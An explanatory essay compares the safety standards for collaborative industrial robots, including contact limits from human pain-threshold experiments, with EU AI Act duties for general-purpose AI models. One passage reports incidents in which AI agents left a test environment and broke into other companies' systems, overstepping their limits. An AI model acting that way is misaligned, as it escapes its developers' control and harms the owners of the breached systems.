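# What AI Regulation Can Learn from the Safety Standards for Collaborative Robots

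## How robots are cleared to touch people, and what general-purpose AI rules require

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is an industrial robot designed to share a workspace with people. Most cobots are jointed arms that load machines, drive screws or pack boxes. They often work without a fence, and one will eventually bump into someone. Safety standards permit this contact but limit the force and pressure on each part of the body. They divide the precautions between the company that makes the arm and the company that installs it, and require an assessment of the finished installation, including the tool attached to the arm.

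A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can perform a wide range of tasks and work inside many different systems. It is sold much like a robot arm, in that one company makes it and many others turn it into products whose details the maker may never learn. The EU AI Act's rules for these models have applied since August 2025, and regulators are still working out what counts as adequate testing. Machinery safety specialists have dealt with a related problem for decades, because the danger of a general tool like a robot arm depends largely on what someone attaches to it and where they put it. The comparison has to be made one mechanism at a time, though, because the harms differ a great deal. A bruise is confined to the place where the robot hit someone, and an instrument can measure the blow in advance, but neither is true of a cyberattack.

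### From the fence to the shared workspace

Industrial robots traditionally worked behind barriers. *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization usually cited as ISO/TS 15066, describes this older approach as keeping operators out of the area while the robot is active. As a result, many jobs that needed a person at some point could not be automated at all. The advantage was that if nobody could reach the arm, its speed and the sharpness of its tool hardly mattered. Without a barrier, both matter, as do where people stand and whether there is a wall behind them.

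The standards now use the term "collaborative application" for the robot together with its tool, workpiece, program and surroundings, where people and the moving robot share space. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) does not use the term "collaborative robot" because "only the application can be developed, verified, and validated as a collaborative application". To show how much the details matter, ISO gives the example of a robot that may handle a small but harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, or a large but harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues. People still use "cobot" in sales catalogues and everyday speech as shorthand for an arm with the features that such an application needs.

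A collaborative application may protect people in three ways, alone or in combination. One is hand guiding, in which the operator directs the robot arm's movement with a guiding device.

Speed and separation monitoring, done properly, keeps a moving robot from ever touching a person. Sensors track the person, and the control system slows or stops the robot so that the gap never shrinks below a protective separation distance. This distance must cover how far the person can walk while the robot reacts and brakes, how far the robot travels in the same time, and margins for an outstretched hand and for measurement error. For example, a person might walk at 1.6 metres per second, a speed commonly assumed in machinery standards, towards an arm that is approaching at 1 metre per second and needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake evenly to a halt. In those 0.4 seconds the person covers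 64 centimetres and the arm 25, so the robot must begin to stop when the two are 89 centimetres apart, before any margins are added.

In power and force limiting mode, the robot may touch a person while moving, by design or by accident, as long as force and pressure stay below the contact limits, the highest values the standards allow for that part of the body. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by the standards-committee member Matthias Umbreit, reports that this mode has become much more important in practice and that such installations usually operate without fences. Pressure limits matter most where an edge or corner of the tool could dig in, and force limits matter most where the contact surface is broad or padded. The limits also depend on whether the robot traps a body part against something and presses (clamping, or "quasi-static" contact) or strikes a body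 part that is free to recoil (impact, or "transient" contact).

Older descriptions and many current articles list four methods. The fourth, in the 2016 ISO specification, was the safety-rated monitored stop, in which the robot halts when a person enters and the control system checks that it stays still. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) moves this "monitored standstill" to the general list of safety functions. A safety function is a control-system function, built to a stated reliability, whose failure would raise the risk of injury. ISO presumably made the change because a robot that has stopped is not sharing its space with anyone while moving, and because ordinary robot cells need the function too.

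### Which document covers what

The main standard, ISO 10218, covers the robot and its application in separate parts, and this division is a large part of the regulatory idea. Part 1 covers the robot as it leaves the factory, which ISO treats as partly completed machinery. EU law uses that category for an assembly, such as a bare arm, that cannot perform a specific application until someone builds it into something else. Part 2 covers the application's design, installation, commissioning, operation, maintenance and disposal.

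The 2025 edition replaced the 2011 editions of both Part 1 and Part 2 and took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Nelson Shea, who heads the working group behind the new edition and works for the cobot maker Universal Robots, writes in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) that Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few. It also sorts robots into two classes, with less demanding requirements for the controls of very weak ones. She also corrects two common misunderstandings about Part 2. A "safeguarded" robot cell does not need a fence, since scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions can protect people instead. And a factory that buys an arm and sets it up itself falls under Part 2 just as a specialist firm would, because the requirements apply to whoever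 does the integration.

The series is precise partly because its scope is narrow. ISO limits it to industrial workplaces where the public is excluded or has restricted access and the people near the robot are working adults. It does not cover medical, military or household robots, or service robots that the public can approach. Even within this scope, ISO concedes that it cannot list every significant hazard because applications vary too much. General-purpose AI has no comparable boundary, and the same model may be used by a bank, a hospital and a twelve-year-old doing homework.

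The third document, ISO/TS 15066, supplied the contact limits. The Robot Report describes it as consolidated into ISO 10218, but Nelson Shea adds that it will eventually become a standard of its own. According to ISO, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 Part 2 took over most of its requirements, including the limits for clamping and impact contact. Yet the ISO catalogue still lists the 2016 specification as current, after a review in 2022, and marks it for revision. The catalogue entry for Part 2 describes the specification as a complement to the new standard.

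ISO is working on a successor to the 2016 specification. It abandoned an earlier proposal on 26 February 2025, the same month it published the new ISO 10218, and began a new project on 23 June. The project's entry at DIN, the German standards body, is titled *Collaborative Safety* and gives its subject as biomechanical thresholds and data. The 2016 drafters noted that the values for power and force limiting would probably change in later editions.

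### How a firm shows that its application is safe

The process starts with a risk assessment. Under the ISO specification, this is the responsibility of the integrator, the firm that combines the robot, tool and surroundings into a working application and is responsible for its safety. The future user should take part. The integrator records which tasks people will do near the robot, how often and for how long, and which contacts are intended or reasonably foreseeable, including those caused by misuse. For each contact, the integrator identifies which part of the body the robot could hit and whether that part would be clamped or could recoil.

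The integrator then reduces the risks in a fixed order. Suppose an arm lowers a metal part into a fixture, and a worker's fingers could end up in between. The integrator should first try to remove the hazard by design, for instance by changing the fixture so that fingers can't fit in the gap or can't get trapped. If that fails, it adds protective measures such as a lower speed, a lower force or an automatic stop. Warning signs, training and gloves come last. Part 2 then calls for checking the result, with a separate clause on the biomechanical limits and an annex on validating applications that rely on power and force limiting.

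In the EU, robots are also subject to the Machinery Directive of 2006, which sets broad "essential requirements", for example on the reliability of control systems and the risks from moving parts. Harmonised standards, which are European standards that the EU cites in its Official Journal, supply the detail. A firm that follows one gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities take the firm to comply with the requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary. BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), the British printing of the European edition, calls the standard "one voluntary means" of meeting the Directive. A firm may choose another means, but then it must itself show that it complies.

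A standard gives the legal presumption only while its reference is listed in the Official Journal, as BSI warns users. The new robot standards existed for about a year and a half before they were listed, and during that time a firm could fully follow the best available robot standard and gain no legal presumption from it. IBF Solutions reports that the references appeared on 7 September 2026, after a judgment of the European Court of Justice led to a dispute over copyright in standards that put their publication in doubt.

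The contact limits appear in an annex that ISO labels informative, while the presumption of conformity attaches to the normative clauses, which state requirements. Formally, then, the limits are guidance on how to meet a requirement, rather than binding maximums like a statutory speed limit.

The last step is conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets its legal requirements. For most machinery, the manufacturer does this alone by compiling a technical file, signing a declaration of conformity and attaching the CE mark, which indicates that the product meets EU law. For a robot application, the integrator usually counts as the manufacturer. Industrial robots are not on the Directive's list of dangerous machines, such as some saws and presses, that may require an outside body's involvement.

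People in the trade nevertheless talk loosely of "certified" cobots. Some makers pay a testing organisation to certify an arm or its safety functions, but that certificate covers only the arm. In most cases, the firm responsible declares that the arm, with a particular gripper at a particular workbench, may safely touch a worker, and no outsider checks that claim before work begins. Robot safety is therefore not a model of independent licensing for AI.

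### What the AI Act requires of general-purpose models

The AI Act also assigns duties by role. The model provider places a general-purpose model on the market. A downstream provider builds an AI system from it, such as a recruitment tool or a coding assistant. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work. The European Commission supervises model providers through its AI Office, while national authorities supervise most high-risk systems.

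Under Article 53, every model provider must keep technical documentation for the regulator, give downstream providers the information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limits, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The Act exempts makers of freely licensed open models from some of these duties. Most of the duties concern documentation, and the closest to robot practice is the information for downstream providers, which is somewhat like a robot arm's instruction handbook.

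Further duties apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model is this capable when the computation used to train it exceeds a set amount. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. The article does not set a level at which a risk becomes too great, so it has no equivalent of a contact limit.

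The Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025, contains much of the practical detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. The lawyer Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers can sign the Code or meet the same obligations another way. On the surface, their position resembles that of a robot firm, which may follow ISO 10218 or use another approach.

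The two differ legally. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated on 21 October 2026, notes that the Commission presents the Code as a compliance tool comparable to harmonised standards, but that only harmonised standards can bring a presumption of conformity. The Act provides for such standards for general-purpose models, but by October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write them.

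In May 2023, the Commission did ask the European standards bodies for standards on high-risk AI systems, which the Act regulates separately by their use. The bodies missed the deadline of April 2025 and then an extended deadline of August 2025. One standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. The European Parliament briefing lists this delay among the reasons legislators postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and, for AI inside regulated products, to August 2028.

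The postponement would seem strange to a robot engineer, because in machinery the application matters most and a bare arm counts as unfinished. In EU AI law, the rules for the model, which is the component, are now enforceable, while the most demanding rules for finished systems are one to two years away. Starting with the model is defensible, because a handful of companies make the most capable ones and some dangers, such as skill at breaking into computers, come with the model into every product. But it leaves weaker protection in the setting of use, which is where robot standards start. National supervision is also thin. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission who their single point of contact for market surveillance would be, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

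Model providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to do so (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports. Refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation is itself an offence. Before it had these powers, the Commission sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months until the company agreed in June. Under the Act, AI models, like robots, can still be released without official approval.

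The AI Office used its powers quickly. Mätzler writes that it sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, and that it has opened channels for public complaints, whistleblowers and downstream providers. The channel for downstream providers has no obvious equivalent in the robot standards, but it seems sensible, since these firms are often the first to notice that a model's documentation is wrong. The staff is small for the task. The evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

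A harder test of the rules came when AI agents, models that act on their own over many steps, broke into other companies' computers in a series of incidents. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and entered the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post, 高 reports. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to AFP, as quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

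*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) both report that lawyers disagree about whether the Act reaches that far. One difficulty is that the Act's duties for model providers apply to models placed on the EU market, and several of these break-ins happened during the companies' own tests.

### Three questions to ask of each mechanism

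The robot rules work because of certain conditions in factories, and a mechanism that relies on one of these conditions may fail in settings that lack it. We can identify the conditions by asking three questions.

An integrator can measure a robot's potential harm where it would occur, by putting an instrument where a worker's hand would be, running the robot into it and reading the force. That reading relates directly to the injury the limit exists to prevent. The easily measured properties of an AI model, such as the amount of computation used to train it or its score on a test, may be several steps removed from anyone getting hurt.

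For a collaborative robot, a named party, the integrator, controls the conditions of use. It chooses the gripper, sets the speed, arranges the workbench and knows roughly who will stand there, so it can meaningfully sign the declaration. The provider of a general-purpose AI model lacks that control, because it signs for a product that strangers will put to uses it has not thought of. A downstream provider knows the use but cannot look inside the model.

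Both robots and AI models can change after they are tested. The 2016 ISO specification calls for a robot's safety settings to carry a unique identifier, such as a checksum (a short code computed from the settings), so that any change shows up. It also requires password protection or something similar against unauthorised changes. A worker can still bolt on a different tool, however. Changes come faster with AI models, and more parties make them. The downstream provider rewrites the instructions, the deployer connects new data and software, and the model provider may update the model they both rely on.

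## The pain experiments behind the contact limits

The contact limits restrict what a person's body may receive from a robot, whereas the first international rule for robots working beside people restricted the robot's own speed, power or force. ISO published that rule in June 2006, in a version of ISO 10218 Part 1. According to *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2007), a robot had to meet one of three conditions for collaboration: a speed of at most 0.25 metres per second at the flange, where the tool attaches; a dynamic power of at most 80 watts; or a static force of at most 150 newtons, roughly the weight of a 15-kilogram sack.

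An inspector could check those figures on a bare robot arm, without knowing what tool it would carry or whom it might hit. Haddadin and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center thought the rule restrictive and "too undifferentiated", and had crash tests to support their complaint. They had driven a lightweight arm into a car-industry dummy at the German automobile club's test centre, and every injury score fell in the lowest quarter of the band that car testers rate as very low injury. They then ran three industrial robots, weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kilograms, into a simplified dummy head. The standard head-injury score, which depends on how violently the head accelerates, stopped rising beyond a certain robot mass, because once a robot is much heavier than a head, adding more weight barely changes the speed at which the head flies off. Even at 3.7 metres per second, the largest robot had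 only an estimated 3.6% chance of causing a serious injury by this measure.

The forces, however, came close to what facial bones can bear, and the team calculated that a heavy enough robot could break most of those bones at between 0.5 and 1 metre per second. Mass mattered a great deal when the person was trapped. In simulations at 2 metres per second, the lightweight arm pressed on a trapped chest with about 740 newtons and the largest robot with more than 14,000. The lightweight arm was also dangerous when almost fully stretched, because in that position modest torques at the joints produce a huge force at the hand. Even moving slowly, it could break a trapped upper jaw, which fractures at about 660 newtons. In *Requirements for Safe Robots*, Haddadin later repeated the warning that light robots can do serious harm by clamping a person.

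These results show gaps in the 2006 rule. A robot could qualify through low speed alone, yet a slow arm could crush a trapped face. It could also qualify with a force of 150 newtons, although Haddadin and colleagues cite an average of 76.5 newtons for a knife to wound bare skin. The same force from a padded surface against a thigh would be well within the later limit of 220 newtons. The force cap was therefore too high for some contacts and too low for others, and changing the number could not have fixed both problems.

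The 2011 edition dropped the power and force caps. Jeff Fryman of the Robotic Industries Association, an American trade body, and Björn Matthias of the robot maker ABB surveyed the new edition in *Safety of Industrial Robots* (2012). They do not discuss the old figures, so the committee's reasons have to be inferred, but the crash tests probably played a part. The contact limits were to come in ISO/TS 15066, which the committee was still drafting, and the data behind them were "still very scant". Standards committees usually write down established good practice, but Fryman and Matthias explain that these experts were developing the knowledge and the standard at the same time. Anyone drafting rules for advanced AI is in the same position.

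The 2025 edition brought back machine-level limits, but only to define Class I, the weaker of ISO's two robot classes. KAN, a German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, gives these limits in *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*, an article on the final draft. The moving arm may weigh at most 10 kilograms, exert at most 50 newtons and move at most 250 millimetres per second. A Class I robot must meet all three limits, whereas the 2006 rule required a robot to meet only one. Multiplying the force and speed limits gives 12.5 watts, less than a sixth of the old power limit.

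A robot that stays under the ceilings faces less demanding requirements, much as a compute threshold decides which duties apply to an AI model. A contact under the ceilings isn't necessarily safe, since 50 newtons through a sharp corner can still break the skin. IBF Solutions expects the vast majority of industrial robots to fall into Class II anyway.

### The first limits for the body, and the choice of pain

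The first limits for separate parts of the body came from IFA, the research institute of DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's accident insurers. IFA developed them with an expert committee on machinery. KANBrief's *Safe workplaces involving collaborative robots* (2010) reports that the metalworking industry's insurer defined harm as tolerable if the collision did not penetrate deep into the skin and cause bleeding, break a bone, or otherwise damage muscles and joints. IFA searched the literature for injury data, set limits on impact force, clamping force and pressure for each region of a simple body model, and spot-checked them in the laboratory. The resulting guide appeared in 2009, and ISO lists it in the bibliography of the 2016 specification.

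The existing literature was a poor basis for setting contact limits. KAN asked the Fraunhofer Institute for Factory Operation and Automation in Magdeburg to review research published in German and English since 1945. According to KANBrief's *KAN study* (2014), the institute searched 245 databases and assessed 1,036 papers. Only 100 related a specific load to a specific effect on the body, and only 37 of those were relevant to collaborative robots. Studies of corpses and animals were little help because they often involved loads far above what a cobot should deliver.

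The insurers therefore needed new experiments, and had to decide whether to measure the load that causes a bruise or the load that causes pain. Fryman and Matthias wrote in 2012 that researchers could not investigate injury thresholds directly and had to infer them from medical studies. Pain was easier to test because a volunteer can report it and stop the test at once. It also normally starts well before the tissue is damaged, and DGUV treats it as a sign that mechanical overload is beginning. A limit near the onset of pain should therefore leave a margin before injury, although nobody knew then how wide the margin was.

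KAN's reservation was that standards should classify contacts by the physical load, as established by research, rather than by the pain it produces. It also proposed two new categories below the existing grades of injury, one for contact too light to hurt and one for small bruises or swellings that heal without treatment, with the onset of pain as the boundary between them. The ISO specification partly met this request, since an engineer using it looks up force limits in newtons in a table and doesn't need to ask anyone whether the contact hurts. The experimenters did have to ask, and much of the later argument concerns the answers they got.

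### One hundred volunteers in Mainz

The University of Mainz tested 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66 for DGUV. The group had 57 men and 43 women, and 40 of the 100 were metalworkers. The university measured each person's pain threshold three times at 29 points, from the forehead to the calf. According to DGUV's *Pain threshold map*, experimenters fixed the person's body in position, partly with vacuum mattresses, and an automatic device called an algometer pressed a plunger against the chosen point. The plunger had a square face 14 millimetres across, with rounded edges. The force rose by 2 to 5 newtons per second until the volunteer felt the pressure turn into pain and pushed a button. One sensor recorded the total force, while a thin film on the plunger recorded how the pressure varied across its face.

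Pain thresholds varied widely among the volunteers. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* gives figures for two of the points. At the chewing muscle, the median threshold was 15 newtons, with the 10th percentile at 9 and the 90th at 26. At the pad of the index finger on the weaker hand, the median was 58 newtons, with the 10th percentile at 35 and the 90th at 102. Most of the variation came from differences between individuals. Thresholds were higher in men than in women and higher in metalworkers than in other people, while age made little difference.

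DGUV counts only 16 bruises in 12,047 measurements. Ten volunteers had very small bruises on the pelvis, thigh or calf, which appeared only from the second round of measurements onwards. This suggests that repeated pressing may make bruising more likely, which is relevant to a worker whom the same robot nudges all day. DGUV concludes that the pain threshold is a safe limit for clamping healthy people and warns against simply applying the results to people who are ill.

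DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) reports that the standards writers set the limits by picking values from this spread of results. For pressure they used the 75th percentile of pain thresholds. Three quarters of the volunteers had already pushed the button to signal pain by that level, so the limit protects about a quarter of people from pain, not three quarters. At the chewing muscle, for example, the median peak pressure at the onset of pain was 66 newtons per square centimetre, and the ISO limit is 110. A robot that just meets the limit will hurt most people slightly, and the standard relies on the gap between slight pain and injury to keep them safe.

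The Mainz plunger was small and fairly hard, so its results suited contact with edges and corners. The force limits for broad, blunt contact still came from the older literature survey. An application has to satisfy both. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, set out the relation in a simple form:

highest permitted force = the smaller of (pressure limit × contact area) and the force limit

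For the back of the non-dominant hand, the ISO clamping limits are a pressure of 190 newtons per square centimetre and a force of 140 newtons. If the pressure is even across the contact area, both limits are reached at once when that area is about 0.74 square centimetres, a square less than 9 millimetres across. Smaller contacts reach the pressure limit first, and larger ones reach the force limit first. The pressure is seldom even, so in practice an engineer has to check both values.

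*From Head to Toe* (Behrens and Elkmann, 2019) describes two impacts, filmed in slow motion, that show why pressure matters as well as force. In each, a pendulum of about 16.5 kilograms hit a volunteer at roughly 1 metre per second. The first impact reached 928 newtons, with a peak pressure of 80 newtons per square centimetre, and the volunteer rated the pain at 3. The second reached 292 newtons, but its peak pressure was 366 newtons per square centimetre, and the volunteer rated the pain at 4.

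### One hundred and twelve volunteers in Magdeburg

Behrens and Pliske explain that most of the limits in the 2016 specification were provisional because the committee had no complete set of verified values when it published. The Fraunhofer institute in Magdeburg ran three studies between 2015 and 2019 to supply one. The 112 volunteers, 68 men and 44 women, were all of working age. Before the first test, doctors assessed the risk at each point on the body and ruled out the neck muscle, since a blow there might affect nerves that control vital functions and cause the volunteer to faint. That left 28 locations. The team began with the arms and legs, which tolerate loads well, and moved on to the head and trunk only after it confirmed that pain came long before injury.

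For clamping, the team used the same kind of algometer as Mainz. An experimenter turned a crank that pushed the plunger forward at 1 millimetre per second, and the volunteer used a hand-held switch to make it spring back at the first slight pain. For impacts, a pendulum swung into the body part at up to 1.25 metres per second. The experimenter raised the speed after each blow by 0.05 metres per second, or by 0.01 for the head, until the volunteer said "stop". The true threshold lay between the last painless blow and the first painful one, so the team took the midpoint. It used two contact shapes, the small metal square from Mainz and a foam disc 3 centimetres across. Volunteers wore sleep masks, and headphones playing nature sounds, so that they wouldn't tense up before a blow.

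The tests produced about 29,000 observations. The difference between men and women was statistically significant for 45 of the 96 combinations of body location and type of contact. The team found no consistent difference for the forehead, temple or fingers, but a large one for the breastbone, upper arm and kneecap. Some comparisons included only ten women, so the sample may have been too small to detect a difference. The team cites earlier research that put the minimum sample at 41 men and 41 women for a 70% chance of detecting one.

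Because of these differences, any single limit depends on whom it is for. The Fraunhofer team built this into a statistical model, which fits a log-logistic curve (a skewed bell shape with a long upper tail) to the thresholds at each location and shifts it according to the share of men. Solving the model for the limit gives:

limit = e^(β₀ + β₁m) × (q / (1 − q))^α

Here m is the share of men in the workforce and q is the chosen percentile, written as a fraction. The other three numbers come from the data: β₀ sets the general level, β₁ sets the difference between the sexes, and α reflects how much individuals vary.

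For a blunt object clamping the breastbone, these are 3.61, 0.64 and 0.30. At the 75th percentile, the formula gives 51 newtons for a workforce of women, 97 for a workforce of men, and 80 for the mix that the team assumed, which was 70% men. Using the 25th percentile instead, so that three quarters of people would feel no pain, would lower the limit for that mix to about 42 newtons. The choice of percentile therefore affects the limit about as much as the difference between men and women does, and experiments cannot determine which percentile is right.

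The mixed figure also obscures a large difference between women and men. With these numbers, a force of 80 newtons on the breastbone would hurt about 93% of women and 61% of men. In a workforce that is 70% male, that is about 70% of workers. The formula gives 75% because it treats the workforce as one average person who is 70% male. An employer could use the model to set a stricter limit for a workplace staffed mostly by women. That doesn't settle whether anyone should run robots at different speeds for different shifts, but a standard that must work in any factory would do better to base its limits on the more sensitive group.

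The Magdeburg results also cast doubt on the Mainz pressures, which had been the best-supported part of the table. As a check, the Magdeburg team tested 11 people with the plunger and method used in Mainz. The Mainz pressures were higher at every location but one, often several times higher. For the abdomen, the 90th percentile was 335 newtons per square centimetre in Mainz and 49 in Magdeburg. The film on the plunger did not reach its rounded edges, so both teams had to estimate the pressure there. The Magdeburg team ran out of money before it could validate the method.

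The Mainz figure seems too high. Mainz measured a force of only 36 newtons on the abdomen, an average of about 18 newtons per square centimetre over a face of just under 2 square centimetres. A peak pressure 18 times that average is hard to believe on soft flesh, which tends to spread a load. The Magdeburg sample of eleven people is small, but an earlier Korean trial with 90 men came much closer to the Magdeburg values. The ISO pressure limit for the abdomen is 140 newtons per square centimetre, and the Fraunhofer team proposed 50.

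### Korean trials, and a comparison with the ISO limits

In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds in Physical Contact*, Han, Park and colleagues (2022) also measured how much more people can take after pain starts. They clamped 40 healthy men in their twenties at all 29 points, using a hard probe to measure pressure and a soft one to measure force. Each man pressed a button when pain began, and the experimenter kept increasing the load until the man could no longer stand it. The researchers photographed the skin at least a day later and asked about remaining soreness. A few men had reddened skin or slight bruises, but a specialist found that none needed hospital treatment.

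The table gives the 75th-percentile forces in newtons. The ISO impact limits are twice the clamping limits. The Fraunhofer figures are the limits the team proposed for a workforce of 70% men.

| Place on the body | ISO, clamping | ISO, impact | Fraunhofer, clamping | Fraunhofer, impact | Han and colleagues, clamping, pain begins | Han and colleagues, clamping, unbearable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
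| Chewing muscle | 65 | not allowed | 40 | 70 | 36 | 110 |
| Breastbone | 140 | 280 | 80 | 110 | 50 | 246 |
| Upper arm (deltoid) | 150 | 300 | 100 | 110 | 59 | 307 |
| Forefinger pad, weaker hand | 140 | 280 | 150 | 390 | 157 | 529 |
| Back of the weaker hand | 140 | 280 | 150 | 250 | 96 | 460 |
| Thigh | 220 | 440 | 140 | 200 | 87 | 261 |

*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a recent review, describes limits of this kind as "quantifiable and enforceable metrics". They are, but the first two columns of numbers have a weaker basis than their precision suggests. They rest on the assumption that people tolerate twice as much force in an impact as in clamping, whereas in the Fraunhofer figures the ratio is about 2.6 for the fingertip and barely above 1 for the upper arm. As a result, the ISO impact limit for the upper arm is nearly three times the force at which most of the Magdeburg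 volunteers felt pain, while the limit for the fingertip is stricter than it needs to be.

Some of the gap may come from the test method. The Fraunhofer team strapped the body part down, although the ISO impact limits assume that it can recoil. A second Korean trial, *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety in worker-robot collaborative operations*, left it free to move. A pendulum of about 13 kilograms hit 37 men aged 19 to 32 on the upper arm and thigh at 0.8 to 2 metres per second. The pain thresholds were higher than in the Fraunhofer tests but still lower than the ISO limits. The paper attributes much of the difference between the two studies to contact area, because a given force hurts more through a small disc than through a large surface. Even for blunt contact, a suitable force limit therefore seems to depend partly on the contact area.

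The older force limits may also have been meant to prevent injury rather than pain. The insurers' original definition referred to bleeding and broken bones, and the second Korean team still interprets the ISO impact limits as the onset of injury, while Fraunhofer interprets the whole table as the onset of pain. If the second Korean team is right, the high force limits do not contradict the pain experiments, but the table mixes two criteria and its users can't easily tell which one applies.

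The committee warned users in 2016 that the values would probably change. DGUV reports in its *Medical/biomechanical requirements* that the standards committees have the Fraunhofer results and will take them into account in the next revision. This is an encouraging precedent for AI regulation. If the committee had waited for good data, it would have published nothing for years. Instead it published weak numbers with a warning, which gave researchers something definite to test and correct, though the corrections have been slow to reach the standard.

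### Whom and what the experiments leave out

Behrens and Elkmann point out that the 2016 specification does not allow impacts to the head or neck. Integrators must therefore make sure the robot cannot strike a worker's head, even when the worker bends down to pick up a screw. The Fraunhofer team did test impacts on 20 people, to the forehead, temple, jaw and lowest neck vertebra, and proposed limits for them. Its limits for the neck muscle have little evidence behind them, because its doctors had excluded that muscle from the tests. The team instead multiplied the temple values by 1.2, the ratio Mainz had found between the two places in clamping tests.

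All the volunteers were healthy adults. The Fraunhofer doctors turned away anyone with a condition that might cause complications or distort the results, and the two Korean trials that tested pain in clamping and impact used only young men. The robot standards cover only working adults, but that is still a much broader group than volunteers who passed a medical examination. Factories also employ people with diabetes, people on blood-thinning drugs and pregnant women.

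It isn't clear that manual workers have higher pain thresholds than other people. The Mainz study found higher thresholds among metalworkers, and the body that commissioned the Fraunhofer studies at first wanted at least 30% of the volunteers to be blue-collar workers. But the Fraunhofer team dropped the quota from the third phase on, partly because including blue-collar workers had not affected the results as expected.

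Strictly speaking, each limit also applies only to a single point on the body. Pain thresholds can vary over a few centimetres of skin, and the Fraunhofer team warns that its values may not hold for the area around the places it tested. A robot may hit the thigh somewhere other than the tested point in the middle of the muscle. Another uncertainty is when participants choose to stop the test, because people differ in how much discomfort they call pain. Practice runs and repeated measurements reduce this problem but do not remove it.

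### Is pain too strict a limit?

Several researchers think the contact limits could be higher. The onset of pain is the lowest measurable level of stress above mere discomfort, and the Fraunhofer team expects limits at that level to make cobots slow. The team estimates, from a few small studies, that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the load at which pain begins, and it has called for a debate about slightly higher limits. Han and colleagues go further and suggest basing the limits on the greatest pain people can bear, which they expect to raise productivity at little extra risk.

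Their proposal is much harsher than it sounds, because it also sets the limit at the 75th percentile. At that limit, three quarters of their healthy young volunteers would already have found the pain unbearable. A worker in that much pain might also jerk away and hit something else, which a volunteer strapped into a test rig cannot do. Few people would choose to work beside a machine that could hurt them this much several times a week, even if it left no bruise.

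The Fraunhofer argument is more serious, but its factor of three needs better evidence. In a pilot study, the institute let a pendulum strike the arms and hands of groups of 14, 4 and 3 volunteers until a bruise or swelling appeared, with more than a week between blows. Behrens and Elkmann report that visual examination missed some injuries and MRI scans were more reliable. If so, a margin based on visible bruises is probably too generous. One of their slides puts the pain thresholds above the injury thresholds. This conflicts with the team's later account and may be a slip, but it shows that the matter was still unsettled in 2019.

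DGUV takes a middle position, using either the onset of pain or the onset of injury (swelling or a small bruise) as the permitted severity, depending on the collision risk at the particular workplace. That seems sensible, since one bruise a year is different from a painful knock every hour. The Fraunhofer team concedes that pain may not be the ideal criterion but says using it will most likely prevent injuries. None of the 112 volunteers in its pain tests suffered even a slight injury.

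### Who paid, and who sat on the committee

Accident insurers paid for most of the German work. DGUV financed the Mainz study, and its institute IFA designed the algometer. BGHM, which insures the wood and metal industries, initiated and funded the Fraunhofer pain studies, with further grants from DGUV. These organisations pay when a worker is hurt, so they have a reason to prefer low limits. They also have reasons to want cobots in factories. Behrens and Pliske mention better ergonomics, jobs for people with special needs, and less temptation to bypass safety guards, since cobots can work without them.

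Companies with an interest in faster robots supported other parts of the research. The robot maker KUKA and the carmaker Daimler backed the pilot study on injuries, the one most likely to justify higher limits. In Korea, the industry ministry funded the impact trial, and two people who co-wrote both Korean papers worked for a company called Safetics. A Fraunhofer researcher also co-wrote the impact trial paper, so the trial's agreement with the Magdeburg results is not fully independent.

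Some of the same people and groups also worked on the standards. KANBrief reports that the insurers' expert committee, which commissioned research together with IFA, was also active on the ISO committee that wrote the robot standards. Matthias Umbreit, the committee member who explained the new edition for IBF Solutions, co-wrote the Fraunhofer team's published analysis. Industry was represented too, including by Nelson Shea of Universal Robots, who heads the working group. So the insurers helped to write the first guide, pay for the experiments that tested it, and turn the results into a standard. This probably explains why the research answered the questions the ISO committee needed answered. It also makes outside checks more important, but these are difficult because the full Fraunhofer data set legally belongs to the study's contractor and is not readily available to other researchers.

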